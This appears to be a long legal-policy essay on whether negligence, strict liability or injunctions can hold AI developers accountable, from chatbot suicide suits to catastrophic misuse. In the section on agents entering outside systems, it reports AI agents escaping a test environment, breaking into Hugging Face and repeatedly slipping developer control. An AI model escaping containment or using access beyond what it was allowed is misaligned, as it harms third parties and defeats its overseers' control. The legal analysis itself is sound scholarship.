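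Scholars can also suggest specific duties before courts have decided many cases. Yao proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard for AI systems that act on a user's behalf. In one of his examples, a man asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at Davos, and while he slept, the agent agreed that he would pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a sponsorship. Yao would expect developers to build systems that check with the user at such points and log what happened. A court could apply that duty without deciding how dangerous AI is in general.

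For catastrophic risks, the most detailed source is probably developers' published safety frameworks, which typically describe the dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments to SB 53, Wiener's 2025 bill, recast its earlier safety and security protocols as "frontier AI frameworks" and limited them to large developers. A plaintiff could use a company's framework to show that the company had broken its own promise, or a rival's framework to show that a stronger precaution was practical. A developer could check the same documents before release. If four of its five main rivals test whether their models can help with biological weapons and it doesn't, its lawyers can see that it has a problem without waiting for a court ruling.

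However, a company has a reason to promise less if it knows a court may hold it to its framework. Since only a few companies build frontier models, a change by one or two of them can alter what counts as normal practice.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows how this could happen. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped that pledge in a new version of the policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A plaintiff suing another developer could have cited the old pledge as evidence that a careful company would be willing to stop, whereas that developer could now cite the new policy in its defence.

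The reason for the change also creates a problem for the Hand formula. Suppose a pause would cost each of two developers $200 million, and the harm to avoid is $100 billion. If only one pauses, the probability of the harm falls by 0.1 percentage points, which reduces the expected harm by $100 million, less than the pause costs. If both pause, the probability falls by 0.6 points, which reduces the expected harm by $600 million, more than their combined cost of $400 million. A court that judges each developer separately, and takes the other's conduct as given, could find that both acted reasonably by not pausing.

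Hand's decision about the tugboat radios allows a court to reject the practice of a whole industry. But the radios were cheap, and they would have helped any tug that carried one whatever its competitors did, unlike a pause that works only if rivals join in. The more willing courts are to overrule common practice, the less a developer can rely on it as a guide to what the law requires.

An abandoned promise may still have some value as evidence. The rule that usually keeps evidence of later repairs out of a negligence trial protects improvements made after an accident, so it would not cover a stronger policy that a company dropped before the accident. A plaintiff could use the old policy to show that the company once thought a pause was practical. The company could reply that its competitors had since caught up, and the court would have to decide whether that made it reasonable to carry on.

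## What have courts done with claims of careless AI development?

Supporters of a reasonable-care duty expect courts to work out what it requires as they decide cases. Since 2024, American plaintiffs have sued developers over suicides, killings, fake sexual images and AI agents that broke into other organisations' computers. But as of December 2026, no American court appears to have ruled on how much care an AI developer must take. Judges have mostly decided preliminary questions, such as which court should hear a case and whether a claim can go ahead.

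### Chatbots and suicide

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in a Florida federal court in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that he had become dependent on one of the company's role-playing chatbots, and that the company had designed the service dangerously and failed to warn users. According to *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), the company replied that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred her claims. It also argued that product liability law doesn't cover services or ideas, and that Garcia had not identified any legal duty it owed.

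In May 2025, the judge let the claims of defective design and failure to warn go ahead. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether they would support a claim. Lawyers have described the ruling differently. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the judge treated the chatbot as a product because Garcia's allegations concerned specific design features, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* reports that the question remained open. Both descriptions may be fair, because a judge can revisit a preliminary ruling once there is evidence. The judge also let the company rely on its users' free speech rights but was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

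The parties then settled, so no court decided whether Character Technologies had been careless. A settlement may compensate a family and lead a company to change its product, but it gives other developers no ruling to follow.

Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT validated his self-destructive thoughts. Tyson & Mendes' *Raine v. OpenAI*, a law firm's summary, lists seven claims that draw on product liability and negligence. The parents argue that OpenAI already had suitable safeguards, since it had programmed ChatGPT to refuse some requests, such as those violating copyright, and could shut down conversations that crossed a danger threshold. OpenAI denies causing Adam's death and blames his misuse of ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

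In February 2026, the San Francisco court brought Raine and eleven similar cases together before trial. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs' motion described eight of them, five involving deaths. In four, the families rely partly on negligence *per se*, arguing that OpenAI broke a California criminal law against deliberately helping or encouraging someone to commit suicide. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) says the Raines also argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. A court could accept either argument without deciding which tests or safeguards a careful developer would have used. Early in 2026, Mondaq noted that the Raine court had not resolved duty, defect or causation, and it seems not to have ruled on them since.

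A newer case bears more directly on what care requires. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026 after ChatGPT allegedly gave her a 25-day schedule for stopping her medication. Her parents' lawyers point to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rulebook for its models. Under the Model Spec, users can't override the rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but the guidance against giving regulated medical advice has less authority. The lawyers argue that OpenAI "knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed", as IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports.

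The rulebook is good evidence that a firm limit was technically possible, but not that its benefits would have outweighed its burden. OpenAI has said that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health every week. Under the Hand formula, the burden of refusing all prescription advice would include the useful answers those people would lose. A narrower limit, such as refusing to plan the withdrawal of a seizure drug without a doctor, would deprive them of far fewer useful answers, and the family would have a stronger case that a careful developer would have adopted it.

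### When a user harms someone else

Some plaintiffs are suing over violence by ChatGPT users. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in Connecticut, after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions. His mother's estate sued OpenAI in a California state court, and his own estate sued in a federal court. OpenAI asked the federal judge to dismiss the federal suit because of the state one. The judge refused in April 2026, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He reasoned that whether the chatbot encouraged harm to others and whether it encouraged self-harm might be separate questions. The ruling lets both suits continue but doesn't decide whether OpenAI was careless.

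OpenAI also faces several suits over a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 that killed two people. Vandana Joshi, whose husband was killed, alleges that ChatGPT failed to recognise the threat in its conversations with the accused gunman. In October 2026, OpenAI asked a Florida federal court to dismiss three of the suits. It argued that ChatGPT is not a product and that a chatbot isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). It has also argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and in late November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the amended claims too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

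Suits over a mass shooting in Canada raise a similar dispute about duty. California requires psychotherapists to act if a patient makes a credible threat against someone. OpenAI told a California federal court in November that it should not have to meet the same standard (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). If the court agrees, it may never need to decide whether OpenAI monitored dangerous conversations carefully enough.

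### Fake images and misleading claims

Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Elon Musk, sued his company xAI in New York in January 2026. She alleges that people used its Grok chatbot to make sexual images of her, including one altered from a photograph taken when she was 14. She wants damages for emotional distress and a court order to prevent more such images, and her lawyer has called Grok "a not reasonably safe product", according to The Independent's *Mother of Elon Musk's child sues his AI company*.

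Courts have spent most of the year deciding where the cases should be heard. xAI moved Ashley St. Clair's suit to federal court and sued her in Texas, claiming that its user agreement required her to sue there. In October, a Texas judge refused to dismiss xAI's suit (Clough, 2026, *Ashley St. Clair Can't Toss XAI Forum Clause Suit*). In September, a California judge declined to pause or move to Texas a proposed class action by other women over Grok images (Konnath, 2026, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*). None of these rulings concerns how carefully xAI designed Grok.

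The type of harm could also defeat a claim. According to Mondaq, a federal judge in New York held in a December 2025 gambling case that the state's law requires physical injury for a product liability claim. A plaintiff who brings such a claim over distress alone could therefore lose even if a safer design would have been cheap.

State attorneys general have mostly taken a different approach. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states filed coordinated suits on 14 October. Their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Texas has also sued under its consumer-protection law. A court could find that OpenAI misled its customers without deciding how safe ChatGPT should have been.

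### Agents that entered outside systems

In July 2026, AI agents escaped a test environment where OpenAI was testing the cyber capabilities of experimental models. The agents, which ran on those models, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack involved about 700 agents and lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI has acknowledged that the incident was serious. Anthropic and Google have since disclosed unauthorised access during their own tests, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*.

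At the end of September, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI over an autonomous hack of Hugging Face. LASST sued under California's computer-access law and Unfair Competition Law, and asked for an order barring OpenAI's agents from other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit", according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. Hugging Face is not a party to the suit and worked with OpenAI to deal with the breach. Florida's attorney general has also cited the hack in asking a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*.

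California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, claiming unfair competition and public nuisance (conduct that unreasonably harms a community or a large number of people). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* does not list negligence among its legal grounds, but many of its allegations would fit a negligence claim. Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own policies, missed signs that agents had already escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. He also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that this figure comes from the company's own reports and does not mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks. No court has ruled on any of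 these allegations.

The nuisance claim could lead a court to address reasonable care, because California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. This argument resembles the weighing in the Hand formula, but the state can seek an injunction without first proving the kind of damage that negligence requires.

California is also asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court treated 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalties would total $400,000, far less than SB 1047 could have allowed for a single violation.

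### Would a negligence claim over the attack succeed?

If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence, it could establish a duty of care more easily than the families in the shooting cases. OpenAI was running the agents itself, so Hugging Face would not have to show that OpenAI should have controlled a criminal user.

To prove breach, Hugging Face would have to identify a precaution a careful developer would have taken. LASST complains that OpenAI turned off safeguards and then supervised the agents poorly. Turning off safeguards may be reasonable if a test is meant to find out what a model can do without them, but it makes secure containment and close monitoring more important. OpenAI might respond as it did to California, by saying that the suit singles it out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab", quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.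 That defence is weak if other laboratories could have monitored their agents cheaply but did not, because a whole industry can be careless, as Hand held in the tugboat case. It is stronger if those laboratories used good safeguards that failed anyway.

A court would have better numbers here than in a dispute about catastrophe. Closer monitoring that cost $5 million and prevented 40 incidents, for example, would have been worth the money if those incidents caused more than $125,000 of harm each on average. But the court could count only what OpenAI knew or should have known before the July attack. It would also need to know how many tests the company ran and how serious each failure was. Bonta alleges that OpenAI has refused to give his office detailed information about the incidents.

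Causation might limit how much Hugging Face could recover. If better containment would have kept the agents inside the test environment, OpenAI's failure to provide it caused the whole attack. If the agents would have escaped anyway and closer monitoring would have stopped them after a day, poor monitoring caused only the harm after that point.

OpenAI could also argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack, which Hugging Face's chief executive called "very weird and unprecedented". But according to Bonta, OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. A court needs to find only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the company has since called the attack a "warning shot". That would make it much harder to argue that a similar future attack was unforeseeable.

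Damage may be the hardest element to prove. Hugging Face probably had to pay people to investigate and repair its systems, but a court might treat that as purely financial loss and refuse to compensate it. Hugging Face would have a stronger claim if the court treated altered or corrupted systems as damaged property. LASST claims that it had to divert resources to educating regulators and the public about the attack. That would be a weak basis for a negligence claim, because LASST chose to respond to an attack on someone else.

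### How quickly does case law form?

Even in simpler cases, courts take years to say what care requires. Hand decided the tugboat-radio case four years after the storm. The lead case in California's coordinated suits against social media companies dates from 2022, and in October 2023 the Los Angeles County Superior Court ruled on whether claims could proceed (*Social Media Cases*, 2023). In November 2026, an appeals court was still deciding which plaintiffs could sue, and it agreed with a lower court that four school districts could not pursue negligence and nuisance claims (Curley, 2026, *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*).

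The ChatGPT cases may take at least as long. National Law Review expects their main preliminary questions, including whether a chatbot is a product, to reach appeals courts before the end of the decade. OpenAI has already withdrawn GPT-4o, the model at issue in many of the cases, from its consumer app, so any court ruling on how OpenAI should have tested it may come when few people still use it.

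Hearing the cases together may save time, because one judge can rule on shared questions. But a trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts, and Bernard and Hendrix note that nine state courts will consider many of the same claims by attorneys general in parallel. A jury verdict would settle even less. Jurors usually decide whether the defendant was negligent without explaining which precaution it should have taken, and another jury can reach a different answer on similar facts. Developers would still learn from a series of verdicts, especially about how much a failure might cost them, but lasting legal guidance would have to come mainly from appeals.

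Settlements may also distort the guidance courts give. If developers settle the cases they are most likely to lose, the claims left for judges to decide will be weaker on average, and published decisions could make the duty look less demanding than it is.

### Do these cases say anything about catastrophic risk?

Some rulings on individual deaths could strongly affect a catastrophe case. If the Florida court holds that OpenAI had no duty to prevent a shooting by a ChatGPT user, a developer could cite that decision after a terrorist used its model to make a weapon. If courts treat a chatbot's answers as protected speech, developers could use that defence even when the answer gave dangerous instructions. An appeals court could decide both questions without estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

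The decisions will be much less useful for judging how much to spend on preventing a very unlikely disaster. OpenAI can search its records for conversations about suicide, count how often ChatGPT responds badly, and test whether a change helps. Nobody has a similar record of AI catastrophes. A ruling that a developer should have ended a conversation with a suicidal teenager would not show a court whether another developer should delay a model for six months when experts disagree about the risk of disaster.

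On 12 November 2026, nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and another AI developer in a California court, asking it to freeze the development of advanced AI. They argue that the companies have no realistic way to stop catastrophes that their own executives say could happen (Atkins 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*). Plaintiffs in a 2023 class action had also asked for a temporary freeze, alleging that over half of surveyed experts saw at least a 10% chance of AI killing everyone (Courthouse News, *OpenAI sued over data collection practices*). Executives' warnings may be better evidence of what the defendants believed than a survey of experts is, but they don't establish how likely a catastrophe is or whether a freeze would do more good than harm. The court may never reach those questions if it finds that the nonprofits have not suffered the kind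 of harm that entitles them to sue.

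## Could a lawsuit deter a catastrophe?

The shooting cases already raise many of the questions a court would face after a much larger attack. Suppose a man with little scientific training uses a company's AI model to help make a pathogen, and releases it at an airport. Thousands of people die, and travellers avoid the city for months. The police find his conversations with the model. The people who sue the developer include a woman whose husband died and the owner of a hotel that lost its guests. Neither had used the model.

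These suits come after the attack, so they can deter a developer only if it expects them when deciding whether to pay for a precaution. How much it should fear them depends on the plaintiffs' chance of winning and how much they could collect.

### Does the developer owe strangers protection from a criminal?

The widow has no contract with the developer, but she doesn't need one. As the legal website Lawfare explained in 2024, a company owes a general duty of care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk.

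It is less certain that the duty covers what a criminal did with the model. In *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a primer for the research organisation RAND, Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey (2024) explain that most American courts hold a defendant liable for carelessly enabling someone else to cause harm, if the harm was reasonably foreseeable. But they call foreseeability a "pliable" concept. The developer's own published warnings about biological weapons would help the widow, but the developer could reply that nobody had ever carried out such an attack. Some courts would require the misuse to have been especially easy to foresee, and others might find no duty even then. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey expect states to differ, as they do over the misuse of guns.

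Judges sometimes refuse to impose a duty because liability would disrupt ordinary business. Ramakrishnan's example is car dealers, who have no duty to check that their customers hold a driving licence. A huge number of possible victims can also count against a plaintiff. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that an employer had no duty to stop workers from carrying Covid home to their families. Infection was foreseeable, but the court worried about the burden of so many claims. A developer would certainly cite that decision after a man-made epidemic, though the widow could answer that the employer did not help anyone make the virus.

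Ramakrishnan thinks excusing developers from all liability for misuse would be indefensible, but he accepts that courts may have to limit the duty so that developers keep offering useful models.

### Which precaution did the developer omit?

If the judge finds a duty, the widow has to show that the developer carelessly omitted a precaution. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey suggest several precautions, including tests for dangerous capabilities, monitoring of users, and safeguards that other people can't easily remove. But Kierans and colleagues observe that frontier developers' practices are often highly opaque, so the widow may not know what the company skipped until a court makes it hand over its records.

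If the records show that managers cancelled a final month of tests on biological misuse, the widow has a specific precaution to argue about, with a known cost. If the developer had run every test that its rivals ran, she would have to argue that it was careless to release the model at all. Weil doubts that negligence law can cover the decision to release a model. Ramakrishnan disagrees, citing *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. The precedent helps the widow in principle, but she would struggle to meet that standard with a model that millions of people use safely.

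Ramakrishnan also proposes that courts let a jury infer carelessness, without further proof, when a model's behavior closely resembles a serious crime. This would help the widow if the man had announced his plan and the model had coached him anyway, but much less if he had asked a series of innocent-looking laboratory questions.

### Would the attack have happened anyway?

The man could have turned to textbooks, scientific papers or another company's model. Suppose the court accepts that he had a 4% chance of success without this model and a 10% chance with it. Out of every ten attacks that succeed with the model, four would have succeeded without it. The chance that this attack depended on the model is therefore 60%, which meets the "more likely than not" standard. If his chance without the model had been 6%, that figure would fall to 40%. To meet the standard, the model must have more than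 doubled his chance of success.

Even 60% may not be enough, because the widow must connect the attack to the cancelled tests, not just to the model. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the tests would have led to a safeguard that denied the attacker the model's help. The chance that they would have prevented the attack is then 0.6 × 0.7 = 42%. Because this is below 50%, she loses, even though each step alone was more likely than not.

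Courts may not be so strict. Ramakrishnan points out that they often relax the requirement to prove causation when the ordinary rules would defeat the claims of a whole class of deserving plaintiffs. For example, if a company fails to warn customers of a danger, many courts presume that the customers would have heeded a warning. A court could similarly presume that a developer would have acted on the results of the tests it cancelled.

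The widow is fortunate that the police found the conversations. If the man had run an open-weight model on his own computer, she might be unable to show which model he used. A developer could therefore reduce its chance of losing a lawsuit by releasing a model's weights, which is riskier, although Ramakrishnan notes that a court might hold that choice against it. *Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024) considers market share liability among other existing doctrines for AI. Under that doctrine, courts have divided damages among a drug's makers according to their sales when victims could not tell whose pills had injured them. But those pills all had the same formula, whereas one AI model may help an attacker far more than another.

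### Blaming the criminal, and losses nobody pays for

The developer would also argue that the attacker's crime broke the chain of causation, but that defence is weak if the omitted precaution was meant to stop this kind of crime. *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions*, an older Texas Law Review essay, predicts that an intervening human act will usually reduce a developer's liability without removing it.

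The reduction varies by state. In California, a careless defendant can owe all of a victim's economic losses but only its own share of losses such as grief. Suppose the widow has lost $2 million of her husband's earnings, and the jury values the loss of his companionship at $3 million. A developer that bears 10% of the blame would owe her $2.3 million.

The hotel owner would probably get nothing, because the attack cost him money without injuring him or damaging his building. Musser's *Software Torts and Software Contracts* (2025) notes that tort law does not generally make developers pay for economic injuries caused by bad code. The same rule applies outside software. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses that had lost customers when a gas leak drove thousands of people from a Los Angeles neighbourhood. After an epidemic,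 the losses of closed businesses might make up much of the total, and the developer would not have to pay for them.

### When the harm is larger than the company

Even if the widow and thousands of others win their lawsuits, the developer may be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages a court could award. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, explains that someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because they can't lose more than they have. A company in this position has too little reason to take care, or to avoid a dangerous activity in the first place.

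Shavell found that this problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $5 trillion, the developer is worth $500 billion, and a $0.8 billion precaution would cut the probability of the catastrophe from 0.2% to 0.1%. The precaution would reduce the expected harm to society by 0.001 × $5 trillion = $5 billion, which is well above its cost.

Under strict liability, the developer loses everything if the catastrophe happens, however careful it was. The precaution would lower its expected loss from $1 billion to $0.5 billion. That $0.5 billion saving is less than the precaution costs, so the developer skips it.

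Suppose that under negligence, taking the precaution clears the developer of all liability. The precaution now cuts the developer's expected loss from $1 billion to zero, so the developer takes it.

More generally, let p be the probability of the catastrophe without the precaution, q the probability with it, A the developer's assets and c the cost of the precaution. If the harm exceeds A, the developer takes the precaution under strict liability when

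c < (p − q) × A,

and under negligence when

c < p × A.

With the figures above, strict liability would lead a developer to take the precaution only if it were worth more than $800 billion, and negligence only if it were worth more than $400 billion. A developer worth $300 billion would skip the precaution under either rule.

### What does the advantage of negligence depend on?

The negligence calculation assumes that the court identifies the right precaution and clears every developer that took it. If hindsight leads jurors to blame the developer whether or not it took the precaution, taking it saves the developer only $0.5 billion, the same as under strict liability.

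Careless developers must also lose reliably. Even if careful developers always win, the precaution is worth its cost to the developer only if a careless one would lose more than 80% of the time. Suppose plaintiffs have a 90% chance of winning on each of four issues (duty, carelessness, causation and the intervening crime). If those chances are independent, plaintiffs win the case only about 66% of the time, so the developer skips the precaution. The limit on economic losses matters less here, because even if victims could recover only a fifth of the $5 trillion, their claims would still be twice what the developer is worth.

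The calculation also assumes that a careless developer pays for every catastrophe, though the precaution, which halves the risk, would prevent only half of them. If courts could tell which half and awarded damages only for those, the precaution would again save the developer just $0.5 billion. If they couldn't tell, the chance that the precaution would have prevented a given catastrophe would be exactly 50%, which is not *more* likely than not, so the developer would owe nothing.

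Most of the developer's $500 billion may also reflect investors' hopes of future profit. Suppose half of it would vanish after a catastrophe, whoever won in court. A careless developer would still expect to lose $1 billion (0.2% of $500 billion), but a careful one would now expect to lose $0.25 billion (0.1% of $250 billion). The precaution would therefore save the developer $0.75 billion, slightly less than it costs.

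Ramakrishnan uses the judgment-proof problem to defend negligence, but in one of his own examples a stricter standard would lead to less care. A developer worth $5 billion could cause $200 billion of harm. It can choose a safety programme costing $10 million, $50 million or $200 million, which would leave a risk of 1%, 0.5% or 0.1% respectively. He argues that negligence gives it a significant incentive to adopt one of the two stronger programmes. With the cheapest programme, however, its total expected cost is only $60 million: the $10 million it spends plus 1% of its $5 billion. If courts require the $200 million programme, which is best for society, the developer does better to choose the $10 million one and risk bankruptcy. If they require only the $50 million programme, it does better to comply.

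Economists have also challenged Shavell's ranking of the two kinds of liability. His model treats care as effort that doesn't reduce the company's assets. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that if care costs money, strict liability leads to more care than negligence. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, also find that negligence may lead to less care. The cost of care probably makes little difference in the $5 trillion example, because the precaution would take less than 0.2% of the developer's assets. It could matter more for a small company that had to spend much of its assets on safety.

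### What if nobody is left to sue?

Some researchers who worry about AI expect human extinction, or a loss of control so complete that courts stop working. No plaintiff could then collect anything, so the developer's expected liability for either outcome is zero. Raising the damages or requiring the developer to hold more assets would not change this.

The people who run the company would presumably die in a catastrophe too, which gives them a reason to be careful. But that reason may not be enough, and liability adds nothing to it. An executive willing to accept a 1% chance of his own death to beat a rival would be imposing the same risk on everyone else.

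Liability for smaller accidents can still help prevent extinction if the same precaution guards against both. Suppose a $50 million monitoring system would cut the chance of a $2 billion accident by three percentage points. It would save the developer an expected $60 million in damages, so the developer would buy it, and any reduction in the risk of extinction would come at no extra cost. But the developer has no financial reason to buy a system that works only against extinction. It might also find a cheap way to prevent the small accidents without correcting the fault behind them. The public would then lose the warning those accidents provide, while the larger danger remained. Weil proposes adding punitive damages in smaller cases to charge developers for this larger danger, since nobody could collect damages after an extinction.

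Using a theoretical model of AI-powered products, Chen et al. found that well-designed liability could produce the right balance of research into AI's general risks. It could not do so for research aimed at extreme risks, for which they concluded that regulation could work better.

### What might a developer fear sooner?

An injunction avoids the judgment-proof problem, because a company can obey an order to wait even if it couldn't pay $5 trillion in damages. But neither California's suit over the Hugging Face attack nor the nonprofits' suit to freeze AI development has yet shown how a court would weigh a catastrophic risk when deciding whether to grant an injunction.

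A developer may also fear what a lawsuit would reveal. Adam Raine's parents allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch GPT-4o a day before Google's Gemini. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly and the model passed. Although the case concerns one death, it has drawn attention to how the company decides when a model is ready, which would also matter in a catastrophe case.

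Some evidence from other industries suggests that this kind of exposure works. Ramakrishnan cites research showing that private plaintiffs' investigations helped bring about car recalls. He also cites a review of several studies, which found that the risk litigation posed to companies' reputations deterred them more than the money they might have to pay. These companies expected to stay in business and had customers to lose, so the findings are a better guide to how a developer will respond to suits like the Raines' than to how it will treat a small chance of a disaster that would bankrupt it anyway.

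The same fear can tempt a company not to run tests that might produce damaging evidence. Ramakrishnan thinks this temptation is stronger for AI developers than for makers of cars and chemicals, because regulators can require those manufacturers to run tests or disclose hazards.

Negligence law gives cautious people inside the company an argument. As Ramakrishnan points out, a general counsel can tell the chief executive that following the best testing practices offers some protection from bankruptcy, which would not be true under strict liability. Directors also have to consider lawsuits from their own shareholders. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. He alleged that the board had no system for overseeing food safety. A board that never discussed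 the risks of its most powerful model could face a similar claim, though a board that received regular reports and made a bad decision would be much safer.

Shareholders can't lose more than they invested in the developer, but many of them have other investments. A pension fund with shares in most large companies would lose money across its portfolio in a $5 trillion catastrophe. It would therefore have good reason to want the $0.8 billion precaution, even if the precaution wasn't worth the money to the developer alone. A founder whose whole fortune is in the developer has no such reason, and at many AI companies the founders have more say than the pension funds.

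There is much less evidence on whether any of these pressures reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) describes the effectiveness of legal and policy measures against such harms as uncertain. It draws on a panel of 24 American experts to identify the most promising measures. Their judgments can help rank the options but can't show what developers do when they fear a lawsuit.

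## Would strict liability or punitive damages do better?

Under reasonable care, people suing over a catastrophe have to name something the developer should have done differently, such as running the month of tests it cancelled. But the most dangerous thing a developer does may be building and releasing the model at all, and courts seldom ask whether that was worth the risk. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares this to a road accident. If he runs someone over in his SUV, the court will ask whether he was speeding, texting or drunk. It won't consider whether he needed such a large car, or whether his trip was worth the danger to other people.

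Weil expects the same in AI cases. If a developer does all the standard testing and a criminal still gets around its safeguards to run a huge internet scam, he thinks the developer will probably not be liable, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold. The Pennsylvania drug case that Ramakrishnan cites suggests negligence law can do a little more than Weil expects.

Strict liability would make the developer consider whether to release the model, without requiring a court to judge that decision. Suppose a developer has taken every sensible precaution, and its model still has a 1% chance of causing $20 billion of harm, or $200 million on average. Under reasonable care the developer would owe nothing for the harm, so it releases the model for an expected profit of $150 million. Under strict liability it expects to pay $200 million, so it waits, provided it has enough assets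 for the threat of liability to deter it. Weil often favors waiting. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he said that a company whose system had a one in a million chance of causing human extinction should perhaps hold it back for six months, until researchers had better tools for understanding it.

### Is building AI like blasting with dynamite?

American courts already apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting. Weil wants them to extend it to the creation of powerful AI systems that nobody fully understands. Judges often use the Restatement of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of American case law, to decide which activities qualify. Under the current version, the Third Restatement, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone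 involved takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage.

The first condition still depends on the disputed probability. A judge who thinks a model has a 4% chance of causing $100 billion of harm would surely call the risk highly significant, but one who puts the chance at 0.02% might not. But the judge would not need an exact figure, and one ruling could cover a whole class of models. The judge would also decide this instead of the jury because, as Weil told AXRP, whether an activity is abnormally dangerous is a question of law.

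The phrase "everyone involved" is a problem in cases of misuse. A man who releases a pathogen at an airport is not taking reasonable care, so his attack doesn't show that the model would be dangerous if everyone took reasonable care. Ramakrishnan notes that courts have generally refused to hold sellers of dangerous things strictly liable for what buyers do with them. In a 1985 case against a gun maker, for example, the Oregon Supreme Court required the danger to be "inherent in the activity itself". Weil's argument therefore applies much better to a system that causes harm autonomously than to one that a criminal uses as a tool.

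Weil can argue that the second condition is met because very few companies build frontier models. But the Restatement's commentary treats power lines and gas mains as common because they reach most homes, even though only a few companies run them. A judge could easily say the same of chatbots that hundreds of millions of people use. Ramakrishnan also expects dangerous capabilities to spread to many more developers, including some outside the United States.

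The older Second Restatement is more favorable to Weil because it makes common usage only one of six factors. The others are how likely harm is, how great it would be, whether reasonable care could remove the risk, whether the activity suits its location, and whether the danger outweighs the activity's value to the community. Under the last factor, a judge would weigh AI's benefits against its dangers, much as in a negligence case.

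A legislature could ignore the Restatement and impose strict liability for certain capabilities, but it would still have to say which ones. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that can attack critical infrastructure by itself. If that counts as abnormally dangerous, what about a model that can find weaknesses in complicated software, or only in simple software? He sees no sensible way to draw the line except by asking how much harm each capability risks, and a court would ask the same thing in an ordinary negligence case.

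### Who pays for the harm, and who gets the benefit?

Suppose the model in the earlier example would also give its users $300 million more in value than they pay for it. The total benefit would be $450 million and the expected harm $200 million, so society would be better off if the model were released. Under strict liability, the developer would still not release it, because it would have to pay for all the harm but would keep only $150 million of the benefit.

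Ramakrishnan considers this a powerful objection, especially for a technology with so many uses. It applies to individual answers as well as whole models. A model that explains safe doses of a common medicine helps many people, but occasionally someone will use the answer to harm himself. If the developer had to pay every time, it would have good reason to make the model refuse too often. Under negligence, it would pay only if giving the answer was unreasonable.

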